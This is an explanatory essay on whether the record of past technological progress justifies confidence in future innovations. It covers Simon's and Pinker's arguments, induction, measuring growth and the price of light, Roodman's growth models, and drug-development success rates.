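# Does past technological progress predict the success of future innovations?

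## What is claimed when people argue from past progress to future success?

Technological optimism is the view that technology will keep solving problems and leave people better off on balance. Many of its defenders argue from history. Over roughly the past 250 years, people in most countries came to live longer, eat better and earn more, and new techniques in farming, medicine, energy and manufacturing contributed greatly to these gains. Optimists infer from this record that the next innovations will probably turn out well too. They make this inference in arguments about climate policy, natural resources, patents and, lately, artificial intelligence. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have disputed it since at least the early 1970s, when a public quarrel broke out over whether economic growth has limits.

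### The argument as its defenders put it

The economist Julian Simon made one of the boldest versions of the argument in an essay that the Cato Institute published in 1995. He saw every reason to expect progress to continue past 2100 "and indefinitely". The US government's *Global 2000 Report to the President* had predicted in 1980 that if present trends continued, the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn rewrote that sentence in 1984 to predict the opposite, and by 1995 Simon judged that their version had come true. Life expectancy at birth in the advanced countries had risen from under 30 years to about 75 in two centuries, food and raw materials had become cheaper, and the air in rich countries was cleaner.

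Simon backed the trend lines with a causal explanation, which he gave to an audience of physicists a year later in *Resources and Population*. Growing numbers of people with growing incomes push up the prices of resources. High prices send people looking for new supplies and substitutes. Most fail, a few succeed, and what they find leaves humanity better off than if the shortage had never come. This is a claim about causes, so a sceptic can test it separately from the trend. Simon also hedged more than his reputation suggests. He granted in the Cato Institute essay that a war or some new pollution might "finish us off". He also allowed for exceptions when he forecast that material life would keep improving "for most people, in most countries, most of the time, indefinitely", a line quoted by a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *We've always had it so good*.

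The psychologist Steven Pinker argues from a wider set of measures. Danaher's *Techno-Optimism*, a 2022 philosophy paper, treats Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) as the paradigm case of optimism about the present. In the book, Pinker argues that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty, rights, happiness and much else have all improved over two and a half centuries or more. He extends this argument to climate change by appealing to the "benevolent forces of modernity that have allowed us to solve problems so far", in a passage quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Technology, Stupid*.

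In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues from examples to a universal rule. He says people responded to starvation by inventing the Green Revolution, the package of high-yield crops and fertiliser that multiplied harvests after the Second World War. They likewise invented electric lighting in response to darkness and vaccines in response to pandemics. He concludes that for any real problem, "we can invent technology that will solve it". He treats every problem on his list as solved except the last, poverty, which he describes in the present tense.

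A fourth version starts from old fears. The podcast *Pessimists Archive* collects past alarms about the telephone, the bicycle and the novel. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* reprints a passage in which the podcast's producers ask, "Why can't we trust our own history?" But a warning can fail to come true because somebody heeded it. Freethink's *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism* recounts that the chemist William Crookes warned at the end of the nineteenth century that the world would run short of wheat, but added that a solution was "clearly within view". He feared a shortage only if nobody pursued that solution. Simon himself, when a physicist asked whether doomsayers had helped to clean up the environment, agreed that people who warn of real trouble do help. A list of unfulfilled warnings therefore mixes groundless fears with dangers that people removed in time,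 and only the groundless fears are a reason to dismiss the next alarm.

### Four meanings of success

Simon forecast averages for whole populations, while Andreessen listed particular inventions. Both speak of success, but evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other, so it helps to separate four meanings of the word.

- Technical improvement: a measure such as cost, speed or yield keeps getting better.
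- Practical success: a particular innovation works as intended and comes into wide use.
- Net benefit: the gains from an innovation exceed its costs, counting everyone affected.
- Avoidance of catastrophe: innovation causes no disaster from which a society cannot recover.

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms to release energy, shows how much these can differ. In the Cato Institute essay, Simon named fission and space travel as the last pieces of knowledge humanity needed to keep growing and getting richer forever. Andreessen calls fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy.

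Whether nuclear power has improved technically depends on the measure. In the 1970s American reactors produced little more than half the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and today they produce about nine-tenths. But the cost of building a new reactor rose over the first decades of that period. Nuclear power has also been only a partial success in practice. Reactors work and supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but Andreessen recalls that President Nixon wanted 1,000 American plants by the year 2000, and the country ended up with about a hundred. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that innovators should hold back until they can show a technology to be safe. The usual rival explanation is construction costs.

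Net benefit is harder to judge, because someone has to decide what to count. Fission's benefits include electricity with little carbon or smoke, and its harms include the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and long-lived waste. Whether to count the bomb as well matters more than any of these. Andreessen counts it and still finds a net benefit. He quotes with approval an atomic energy commissioner who in 1953 praised fission weapons as a shield and fission power as a gift from God. Danaher thinks it would be a stretch to call the bomb good all things considered, even allowing that mutual deterrence may have kept the great powers from fighting. Fission has so far caused no catastrophe that a society could not recover from, but that could change for as long as the weapons exist.

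The Oxford University Press textbook chapter *A Critical Attitude to Technology* describes careful optimists as granting that some technologies did harm while holding that modern technology as a whole brought enormous benefits. But the total can be strongly positive because a few items, such as sanitation and vaccines, were worth a great deal, which makes it a poor guide to the next item. Investors know this well, and the web page that carries Andreessen's manifesto ends with his firm's standard legal notice that past results are "not necessarily indicative of future results". An optimist can fairly reply that funds and technologies differ, because rivals copy a successful investor until the advantage disappears, whereas nobody has to rediscover vaccination. This is a good reply, but it depends on a lasting cause, and the length of the record does not strengthen it.

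### Why the past is evidence at all

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that inferring the future from the past assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic does not guarantee this, since there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change course. Experience cannot guarantee it either, because arguing that the assumption will hold tomorrow because it has always held relies on that same assumption. Bertrand Russell gave the problem its best-known illustration in 1912. A chicken expects food from the man who has fed it every day, until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken's observations were accurate, but it did not know why the man was feeding it.

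Hume's problem counts equally against every expectation, including that bread will nourish and that carbon dioxide will go on trapping heat, so it is not a special objection to optimism about technology. In practice, people treat induction as reasonable when the new cases resemble the old ones in relevant respects and whatever produced the old results is still at work. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what follows if those conditions hold perfectly. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, beforehand, all values of that chance are equally likely. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 300 successes in a row, this is 301/302, or about 99.7 percent, but the probability that the next 300 all succeed is only 301/601, about one half. The formula would also have made Russell's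 chicken more confident each morning that it would be fed, although its chance of being fed was not constant and counting past meals could not have shown this.

The same thing happened to Thomas Malthus, a famous pessimist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, points out that the history available to Malthus ran from the Romans to his own day, and that farming societies like his had seemed permanent throughout. He generalised from nearly all the evidence there was, just as the conditions behind it were ending. Optimists often and rightly cite Malthus as having been proved wrong, but he relied on a historical record several times longer than theirs.

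Resemblance is the harder condition to check. A forecaster who reasons from past cases has to choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it, and any new technology belongs to many such sets. A driverless car is a successor to the automobile, but it is also a networked device that collects data about its passengers, and Quillette's essayist asks what anyone could learn about that from the success of the motor car. The essayist goes too far in concluding that where a technology raises new problems the record of older ones is "simply irrelevant". The history of the motor car is useful for predicting how fast people will adopt a new vehicle, how cities will rearrange themselves around it and how courts will assign blame for crashes, though it is almost no help with surveillance. Because two technologies can be alike in some respects and not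 in others, a forecaster has to choose the reference class to suit the outcome being predicted.

Extrapolation means predicting later values of something by extending the pattern of its earlier values. It avoids part of this difficulty because the forecaster follows one quantity through time and does not have to compare bicycles with software. Next year's solar panel will be much like this year's. But extrapolation can fail when a kind of event occurs that is missing from the earlier data. Quillette gives the example of American housing before the 2008 crisis, when forecasters' models did not allow for a collapse in prices because their data included none.

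### A debate that neither side could win

In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, which argued that scarcity and political crisis could arrive within two generations. Economists replied that technology would let people get around the limits. The law professors Krier and Gillette looked back on this debate in *The Un-Easy Case for Technological Optimism* (1985) and described technological optimism as "a term of art, an article of faith, and a theory of politics".

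Technological optimism was a term of art because it named one position in a debate between self-proclaimed Malthusians, who wanted drastic action soon, and people who advised the public not to worry, or not too much. It was an article of faith because the two camps had quickly settled on an issue that "neither could carry", meaning that neither could meet the burden of proof. People were then left to believe what they wished, and Krier and Gillette think the optimists won because most people wish to be optimistic. This explains how the belief spread, but a belief held for comfort can still be true.

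*A green theory of technological change* (Keary, 2022) explains the political stakes. If rising prices reliably prompt inventors to fix each environmental problem as it appears, nobody has to decide in public who may consume how much, or who should put up with the damage. Faith in invention then gives governments a reason not to intervene.

Keary also explains why the evidence could not settle the matter. Both camps relied on indirect measures of what they were disputing. Human ingenuity may lower the price of copper, and a lack of it may let species vanish, but too many other causes could produce either result. Keary criticizes the optimists and wants to revive the green side of the case, but this objection applies to both camps. Simon wrote in 1996 that all the data from the past had falsified the theory of impending scarcity. But past prices can refute a prediction of scarcity only once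 its date has passed. They cannot refute a prediction about 2050 or establish that a trend will last forever.

### Which premise does history support?

Danaher offers a way of taking the argument apart. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Improvement is not enough on this definition, because a terrible situation can improve and remain terrible. A defender then needs four premises:

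1. The facts premise states how things are, or probably will be.
2. The values premise lists the criteria for judging whether the good prevails.
3. The evaluation premise holds that, judged by those criteria, the facts show the good probably prevailing.
4. The technology premise holds that technology probably plays a key role in making this so.

The historical record supports the facts premise most strongly, as long as the facts are about the present. Danaher observes that more evidence and better inferences can in principle resolve disputes over such facts, including any accusation by Pinker's critics that he leaves out unwelcome evidence. The record supports the technology premise less directly. Child deaths fell after people adopted vaccines, but most of the optimists Danaher discusses also credit markets, science or liberal institutions, and he concludes that material inventions are necessary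 but not sufficient for optimism.

No amount of data can establish the values premise. Pinker responds by using many criteria, so that a critic who doesn't care about income must still account for infant mortality and literacy. Danaher calls this "pluralistic overwhelm". It works against someone who rejects a single measure, but it helps less when one measure improves at the expense of another, or when one group gains what another loses.

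When the argument concerns future facts, its first premise must itself be inferred by induction. Danaher thinks that people can make plausible predictions about technology a few years ahead, but that anything beyond that is dubious. He finds this difficulty just as serious for pessimists. He therefore rejects the strong form of optimism about technology, which holds that the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology alone is enough to achieve this. He defends a modest form that depends on what people collectively choose to do. Andreessen's promise to solve any problem is close to the strong form.

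### The assumption at work in institutions

The belief also appears outside manifestos, including in American patent law, whose constitutional purpose is to promote technological progress. *Techno-Optimism in Innovation Law and Policy* (Lee 2026, *Emory Law Journal*) examines the legislative histories of the major patent acts, executive branch statements and judicial opinions, and finds that policymakers were almost uniformly enthusiastic about innovation. They rarely noticed harms, and when they did, they put off dealing with them, played them down or treated them as someone else's responsibility. Lee contrasts this enthusiasm with the damage from opioids, social media and pesticides, unequal access to inventions, and the money that firms waste on excessive innovation.

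Some of that enthusiasm is to be expected, since people write patent acts to encourage inventors. But the law also in effect presumes net benefit, because examiners check whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, while nobody at the patent office assesses whether it will do more good than harm across everyone affected. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, sees a similar inherited presumption in economics. Researchers at the Science Policy Research Unit in Sussex developed pro-innovation statistical methods to attack *The Limits to Growth*, and MacNeil argues that those methods shaped how later scholars and officials measure innovation.

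### What the inference needs

An argument from past progress can still be good, but it has to start from a fair summary of the past. Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, observe that people remember the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing, which look like strong inductive evidence, but forget the promised technological solutions that never came. In the early 1970s, cancer researchers expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. The drugs improved on earlier treatments but failed to do what was promised. A summary that includes only the improvement will make the next promise look safer than it is.

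The causes of past progress must also persist. Simon's mechanism depends on people who are free to search for solutions and who profit from finding them, and he wrote in the Cato Institute essay that economic liberty, respect for property and fair market rules were essential to it. If those conditions weaken, the trend may keep rising for years before the effect becomes visible. New cases must also resemble past ones in whatever respect the forecast concerns. That assumption is easier to defend for the price of next year's solar panels than for a machine that does something no machine has done before.

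Finally, the argument requires that losses be limited. Learning by trial and error works when a society can survive its errors. Leaded petrol did widespread harm to people's brains, as Quillette's essayist recalls, but governments could still ban it and refiners could make something else. If an innovation destroyed the society using it, no number of earlier gains would make up for that, and there would be no later gains to add to the average.

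## How is the long-run record of progress summarised?

Most summaries of long-run progress rely on four numbers: income per person, life expectancy, the share of children who die young, and the share of people in extreme poverty. Each is an aggregate measure, a sum or average over many people or products. All four have improved greatly since about 1800, and no plausible error in the early figures would reverse that. But the size of the improvement depends on decisions about what to count, and forecasts depend on them even more.

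### Four headline series

The best-known income series comes from the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's historical income estimates. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), world GDP per person (the value of goods and services produced, divided by population) rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, nearly a fourteenfold increase, or about 1.3 percent a year. The current release covers 169 countries and runs to 2022.

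To build the series, researchers start from a benchmark year with price comparisons across countries. They convert incomes into a unit that buys the same amount everywhere, then work backwards using estimates of each country's growth. The choice of benchmark changes the results. The project's 2018 version followed current statistical practice but produced incomes that clashed with what economic historians believed, so the researchers partly returned to Maddison's approach in the *Maddison Project Database 2020* (2020). Even in well-documented Britain, two wartime inflations make price data for 1908–1950 doubtful. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) reproduces the researchers' explanation that they adjusted the British series to fit a comparison from 1907–09, a choice they leave for later work to assess. Errors like these can reorder countries or move the start of growth by decades,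 but they could erase the rise altogether only if people in 1820 were about fourteen times richer than estimated.

Life expectancy at birth is the average age that newborns would reach if the death rates of their birth year applied throughout their lives. Global life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. Sweden has national death records from the mid-eighteenth century, but most of Asia and Africa had none until the twentieth, so historians fill the gaps using parish registers, scattered censuses and comparisons with better-documented places. Roughly four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with fewer than four in a hundred today. The early child mortality figures also rely on incomplete records, and for many poor countries the modern figure comes from surveys that ask women about their children's births and deaths.

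The figure for extreme poverty is the least certain of the four. The World Bank counts anyone living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices, which is about a tenth of humanity. Its count relies on household surveys, which hardly existed before the 1980s. For earlier dates, economists start from national income and make assumptions about how unequally people shared it. These estimates put at least three-quarters of the world in extreme poverty in 1820. The count also depends on where the poverty line is set. When the Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 in 2025, its count of the extremely poor for 2022 rose by about 125 million.

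### The price of light

Income figures have a deeper problem, because separating real growth from inflation requires a price index, and price indexes account poorly for new products. In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus used artificial light to measure how poorly. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes his experiments. He burned nine kilograms of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the flicker with a light meter. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil. An eggcupful burned all day, and more brightly than the wood.

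Nordhaus used measurements like these to express the light from any source in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of light output. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it takes 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in about one hour. He then estimated how long people in each era had to work to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours. The table uses his estimates as reported in Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, except for the Babylonian one. That estimate comes from Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) and is for the light from a 75-watt bulb burning for an hour, which is almost the same amount.

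| Era and source of light | Work needed for about 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Paleolithic, wood fire | 58 hours |
| Babylon, oil lamp | 41 hours |
| 1800, candles | 5.4 hours |
| 1900, carbon-filament bulb | 13 minutes |
| 1992, compact fluorescent bulb | 0.4 seconds |

The cost in labour fell about eightfold between Babylon and 1800, and about 45,000-fold in the two centuries after that.

Ordinary statistics show almost none of this. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 if one adds up the prices of what people bought to make it, as national accountants do. Measured in cents per lumen-hour, the price fell more than a hundredfold. The labour time needed to buy light fell even further because wages rose. Nordhaus estimates in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* that conventional indexes overstate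 the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

The error arises when people switch products. Suppose kerosene light costs a dollar per 1,000 lumen-hours, electric light costs ten cents, and neither price changes. Households that switch to electricity pay a tenth as much for their light, but a conventional index shows no change because it follows the price of kerosene before the switch and the price of electricity afterwards. *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) adds that statistical agencies often bring new products into the index years late, after the steepest price falls, and give no value to the hours that people once spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps. A price index that rises too fast makes real income appear to grow too slowly, so the fourteenfold rise in world income may be an underestimate.

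Light is an extreme case. Bresnahan and Gordon make a broader comparison by asking whether a shopper with $1,000 would rather order from the Sears mail-order catalogue of 1893 or the one of 1993. Official figures implied that a person needed more than ten times as much money in 1993 as in 1893 to live equally well. They think most people would say three, five or seven times, since the later catalogue had video recorders and the earlier period had no modern hospitals. But a shopper would also want to spend the first few hundred dollars at 1893 prices, on steak at 50 cents a pound. Their multiples are guesses, not survey results, but they suggest a correction for the whole economy that is hundreds of times smaller than the one for light.

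### Units, quality and scale

Corrections for quality can also exaggerate progress. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that the car looks indispensable in a modern suburb, where the shops are miles away. Before cars, people could walk to the shops and greet their neighbours on the way, but a suburban family that has never known this doesn't value it. Judging the car by the needs it helped create therefore overstates its worth. Fashion causes a similar error. If a statistician counts a switch to low hemlines as a new good that makes buyers better off, the switch back a few years later also counts as a gain, so measured welfare rises with every change in fashion.

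Nordhaus's series is open to this kind of doubt at both ends. Paleolithic fires also cooked food and kept people warm, so counting all the wood-gathering as work for light overstates how much work light took at the start. At the other end, the amount of continuous light that a 60-hour week of work could buy rose from about ten years' worth in 1990 to 52 years' worth a couple of years later, because the calculation switched from ordinary bulbs, at 14 lumens per watt, to compact fluorescents, at 68. Most homes still used ordinary bulbs at the time. The best product on sale is the right measure for studying technical improvement, but studying practical success requires knowing which bulbs people actually used.

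The scale of a chart also affects how growth looks. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, steady growth of 2 percent a year looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards, and the apparent take-off moves later whenever somebody extends the chart. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, steady growth is a straight line, so only this axis shows whether growth is speeding up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots world output over 12,000 years both ways. The curve bends upwards even on the logarithmic chart, so the percentage rate of growth has itself risen.

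### What each window predicts

A summary also needs a start date and an end date. In Do the Math's *You Call this Progress*, a physicist imagines one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes to cars, aeroplanes, television and atomic bombs. The second finds cordless telephones, and computers that seem like televisions that respond to typing, but recognises most of what is in the house. The physicist concludes that major breakthroughs have become rarer. However, he counts kinds of device, and counting lives saved might lead to a different conclusion. The end date also matters, because a sleeper who woke in 2026 would find computers that hold conversations and write software, which nobody from 1950 would see as just improved televisions.

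The choice of summary matters much more for a forecast, because simple arithmetic on Roodman's estimates of world output gives very different futures depending on that choice. The estimates start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is four million people multiplied by $400, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. They reach $741 billion in 1820 and about $74 trillion in 2019.

| Pattern extended beyond 2019 | World output in 2100 as a multiple of 2019 |
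|---|---|
| Steady growth at the average of the last 50 years (about 3.5 percent a year) | 16 |
| Steady growth at the average since 1820 (2.3 percent) | 6.5 |
| Steady growth at the average since 10,000 BCE (0.09 percent) | 1.07 |
| Growth that speeds up as output rises, fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE | infinite from about 2047 |

Curves fitted to the same 12,000-year record predict either almost no growth this century or an infinite amount, depending on the curve. Conventional reasoning about the coming decades gives a forecast between these extremes. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) describes 2.5 percent a year or less as a reasonable forecast, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries have less catching up left to do. At 2.5 percent a year, the economy would be about seven times larger by 2100.

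Under ordinary exponential growth, output *Y* rises by a fixed percentage each year. In the simplest version of Roodman's model, the percentage rises with output, so that d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*), where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The solution is proportional to (*T* − *t*)^(−1/*b*), which becomes infinite when the date *t* reaches *T*. On Roodman's fitted line, each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 19 years, as the doubling from 2000 to 2019 did, the next ones take about 13, 8 and 6 years. Continued forever, the series adds up to about 57 years, so output doubles infinitely many times in a finite period.

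Roodman then added random shocks, to represent events like the Black Death, and simulated 10,000 histories. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. For paths that start from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it is 1 in 10^69. The calculation of that chance includes random events and imprecise estimates of the model's constants, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the real probability.

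The equation appears to be at least incomplete. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier years and predicted the next observation, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded 90 percent of the simulated paths. Since 1990, output has been lower than predicted. A model of smooth acceleration therefore misses both the burst of growth in the nineteenth century and the relative calm of recent decades.

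He does not expect infinite output. The equation assumes that each tiny improvement reaches everyone on Earth instantly, but real inventions take time to spread, and any delay would keep output finite. The equation also leaves out natural resources, and when he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion became a collapse. He interprets the infinity as the point where the equation stops applying, and thinks self-reinforcing growth is unstable and can either explode or collapse. If the pattern did continue, he thinks artificial intelligence would be the most likely way for that to happen.

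An earlier case supports this caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, when Roodman wrote.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the same history as a series of jumps. In his model, described in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the economy grows at a steady rate within each "growth mode" and then moves abruptly to a faster one. The modes are hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another change of that size would cut the economy's doubling time from about 19 years to about ten weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century. But only two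 such transitions have occurred, so we can infer little from them about the timing or size of a third.

Statistics alone cannot settle which of these windows to use, but knowing why growth accelerated helps. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. He argues that one theory can explain both facts. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas are getting harder to find, a steadily growing population produces steady growth, which matches the period since 1880. On this account, the recent window is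 the better guide unless something restores the loop, and Davidson asks whether AI could.

The early data are too weak to support much more than this. Before 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of output are mostly estimates of population. The compilers of one widely used population series admit that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A commenter on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that elaborate mathematics offers more insight into such data than informal argument does.

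### Many measures at once

Pinker responds to doubts about any single measure by citing many. *Factfulness* (2018), by Hans Rosling and co-authors, does the same. It charts 16 bad things that are declining and 16 good things that are increasing, from girls' schooling to guitars per million people.

The measures are not independent, however. Suppose that 40 percent of children die at an average age of one and everyone else dies at 50. Life expectancy is then about 30. If child deaths drop to 4 percent and everyone else still dies at 50, it rises to 48. Charts of child mortality and life expectancy would largely show the same change. Income, schooling and nutrition also affect each other, and Danaher observes that many of the optimistic books cite similar facts and studies. The improvements are no less real, but this overlap weakens the forecast, because 32 trends that share a few causes could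 falter together.

The choice of measures is also a concern, because thousands of statistical series exist and a pessimist could fill a book of the same length with carbon emissions, obesity and drug-resistant infections. A fairer test uses measures that people picked before they knew the results. Around 2000, governments adopted the Millennium Development Goals, with targets for 2015. The world met the target of halving the rate of extreme poverty. It missed the target of cutting child mortality by two-thirds, although the rate fell by about half. These results are good evidence for the optimists on health and poverty, but not on subjects outside the goals.

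The philosopher Nicholas Agar raised a different objection in 2015. People get used to better conditions and start to judge their lives by the new standard, and he argues that whole societies do this too. If so, drugs and robots would not make people radically happier, because the improvement would soon feel normal.

Danaher replies that adaptation affects only some kinds of value. A person may stop feeling grateful for good health, but a child who survives measles is still alive, and people who live longer still have the extra years even after they come to expect them. Danaher accepts that each extra year may be worth less than the last, and that there may be a limit to how many years people can gain, but neither point makes the years already gained less valuable. Agar concedes that the objection may apply only to subjective satisfaction and well-being. It is therefore strongest against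 charts of happiness, and against income in countries where most people already have enough. Light is an intermediate case, because people still use it to read after dark even though hardly anyone today takes pleasure in being able to do so.

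## How often do individual innovations, and forecasts about them, succeed?

World income per person can grow fourteenfold even if most attempts at innovation fail, because a few successes can make up for all the losses. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 projects. Ninety lose everything, nine return what they cost, and one returns $200 million. The investor has more than doubled the original $100 million, to $209 million.

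Now somebody offers the investor project 101, which looks much like the others. The average return was $2.09 million, but no single project is likely to return anything close to that. The investor has about a 90 percent chance of losing the whole million and a 1 percent chance of making a profit. The average is also unreliable because it depends on one project. If every project really has a 1 percent chance of the big win, a batch of 100 will contain no winner about 37 percent of the time. With 300 projects, that risk drops to about 5 percent. The past returns are therefore a good reason to fund several hundred more projects, but not to put one's savings into the next one.

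Some economists have proposed financing medicine through funds that spread their money across many drug projects. *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates one with $12.5 billion. In the simulation, shareholders earn an average of 12 percent a year, or 10.3 percent if the chance of success at every stage is a tenth lower.

Actual returns on inventions are about this lopsided. In 2000 the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations, including patents, and found that the top tenth of each set accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of the returns. New firms fail less often than the hypothetical projects, but still often. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year and about half within five years, although some owners close a sound business to retire or do something else.

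### What happens to drug candidates

Drug development has the best records of success and failure, because companies register their trials before they know the results. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group of people. Phase II looks for the first evidence that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47 percent of candidates passed Phase I, 28 percent passed Phase II and 55 percent passed Phase III. Regulators eventually approved 92 percent of the drugs that companies submitted. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the market, or about one in 15.

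That is the lowest figure in the series. Chancellor (2024), of the data company Citeline, notes that a 2014 article put the chance at 10.4 percent. The success rate fell most in Phase I, from more than 75 percent in 2006–08 to less than 40 percent now. Norstella attributes the decline to companies using biological markers to spot hopeless drugs sooner, moving on to harder diseases, and dropping drugs that may work but would arrive after a competitor's. It therefore regards the decline as partly a good sign. That may be right, but success rates alone cannot show whether companies are attempting harder problems or choosing worse candidates.

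Estimates of success rates also depend on the method. Multiplying the success rates of each phase in a single period combines different drugs, since those now in Phase III entered Phase I years ago, when conditions were different. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, regard this method as a source of bias and instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number approved. Whichever method is used, most drugs that companies test in people fail. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 25 publications, collects failure rates for 60 overlapping periods between 1963 and 2017, and the lowest is between 60 and 70 percent. Medicine improved enormously over those decades despite these failures.

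Drug candidates found with artificial intelligence have so far done better than others in Phase I and about the same in Phase II. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 such drugs passed Phase I and 4 of 10 passed Phase II. These samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 96 percent in Phase I and from 17 to 69 percent in Phase II. More recently, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, puts the Phase I success rate of small companies' AI-enabled programmes over the latest three years at 75 percent, well above that of similar companies without AI. The two groups did equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs have finished Phase III to compare.

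Roland's comparison is fairer because it matches companies by size and period. When critics use a general benchmark instead, the result depends heavily on which one they choose. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide for the public, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase I, which would leave AI with hardly any advantage, while Norstella's figure of 47 percent would make the advantage very large. The choice of targets may also explain part of the difference. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on diseases whose biology is already well understood, using chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Such a drug can easily pass a safety test without helping patients.

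If the whole Phase I advantage is real, combining a 75 percent success rate in Phase I with Norstella's rates for the later stages gives a 10.6 percent chance of approval. That would return the industry to about the rate given in the 2014 article. According to ProMarket, Boston Consulting Group also expects a positive but modest overall effect if Phase III success rates stay at their historical level. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that no drug discovered or designed with AI had full US approval as of October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027, but people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

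To succeed in practice, a new drug must be widely used as well as approved. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 and found that only 49 percent ever appeared on a list of the top 3,000 by sales. Some of the others treat rare diseases and were never going to sell widely.

The definition of success can change the measured success rate more than the quality of the drugs does. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* traced 83 drug therapies that researchers had tested on rodents with acute injuries. Three of them, or 3.6 percent, won approval as new drugs for the injury in question. Including approvals with caveats, in only some regions, or for a different condition raises the number to 41, or 49 percent. Seven drugs met some definition of success for the original injury, but six of those later raised major safety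 concerns that the animal studies had not predicted, which puts their net benefit in doubt.

### The failures that histories leave out

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, sorts larger disappointments into three groups in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). One group consists of inventions that people welcomed and later regretted, such as leaded petrol, CFCs and the insecticide DDT. DDT's discoverer won a Nobel Prize in 1948, and the insecticide protected millions of people from malaria and typhus. But it also built up in wildlife, and the United States banned most uses in 1972.

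Other inventions worked but never dominated as their promoters expected. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, and almost everyone still flies below the speed of sound. Smil also puts nuclear fission in this group. The last group contains inventions people are still waiting for, such as cereals that obtain their own nitrogen from the air, as beans do with the help of bacteria. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug imagined in his 1970 Nobel lecture that scientists would develop the necessary bacteria in 1990, but farmers still buy fertiliser.

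Popular histories of technology contain few failures because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from the members that lasted long enough to be recorded. A writer who starts with the drugs in a modern pharmacy and traces each one back to the laboratory will find that they all passed their trials. The 14 of every 15 candidates that failed are not on the shelf, so nothing prompts the writer to look for them. This kind of history can also mislead people about causes, because it may show that successful inventors ignored their critics without showing how many unsuccessful ones did the same.

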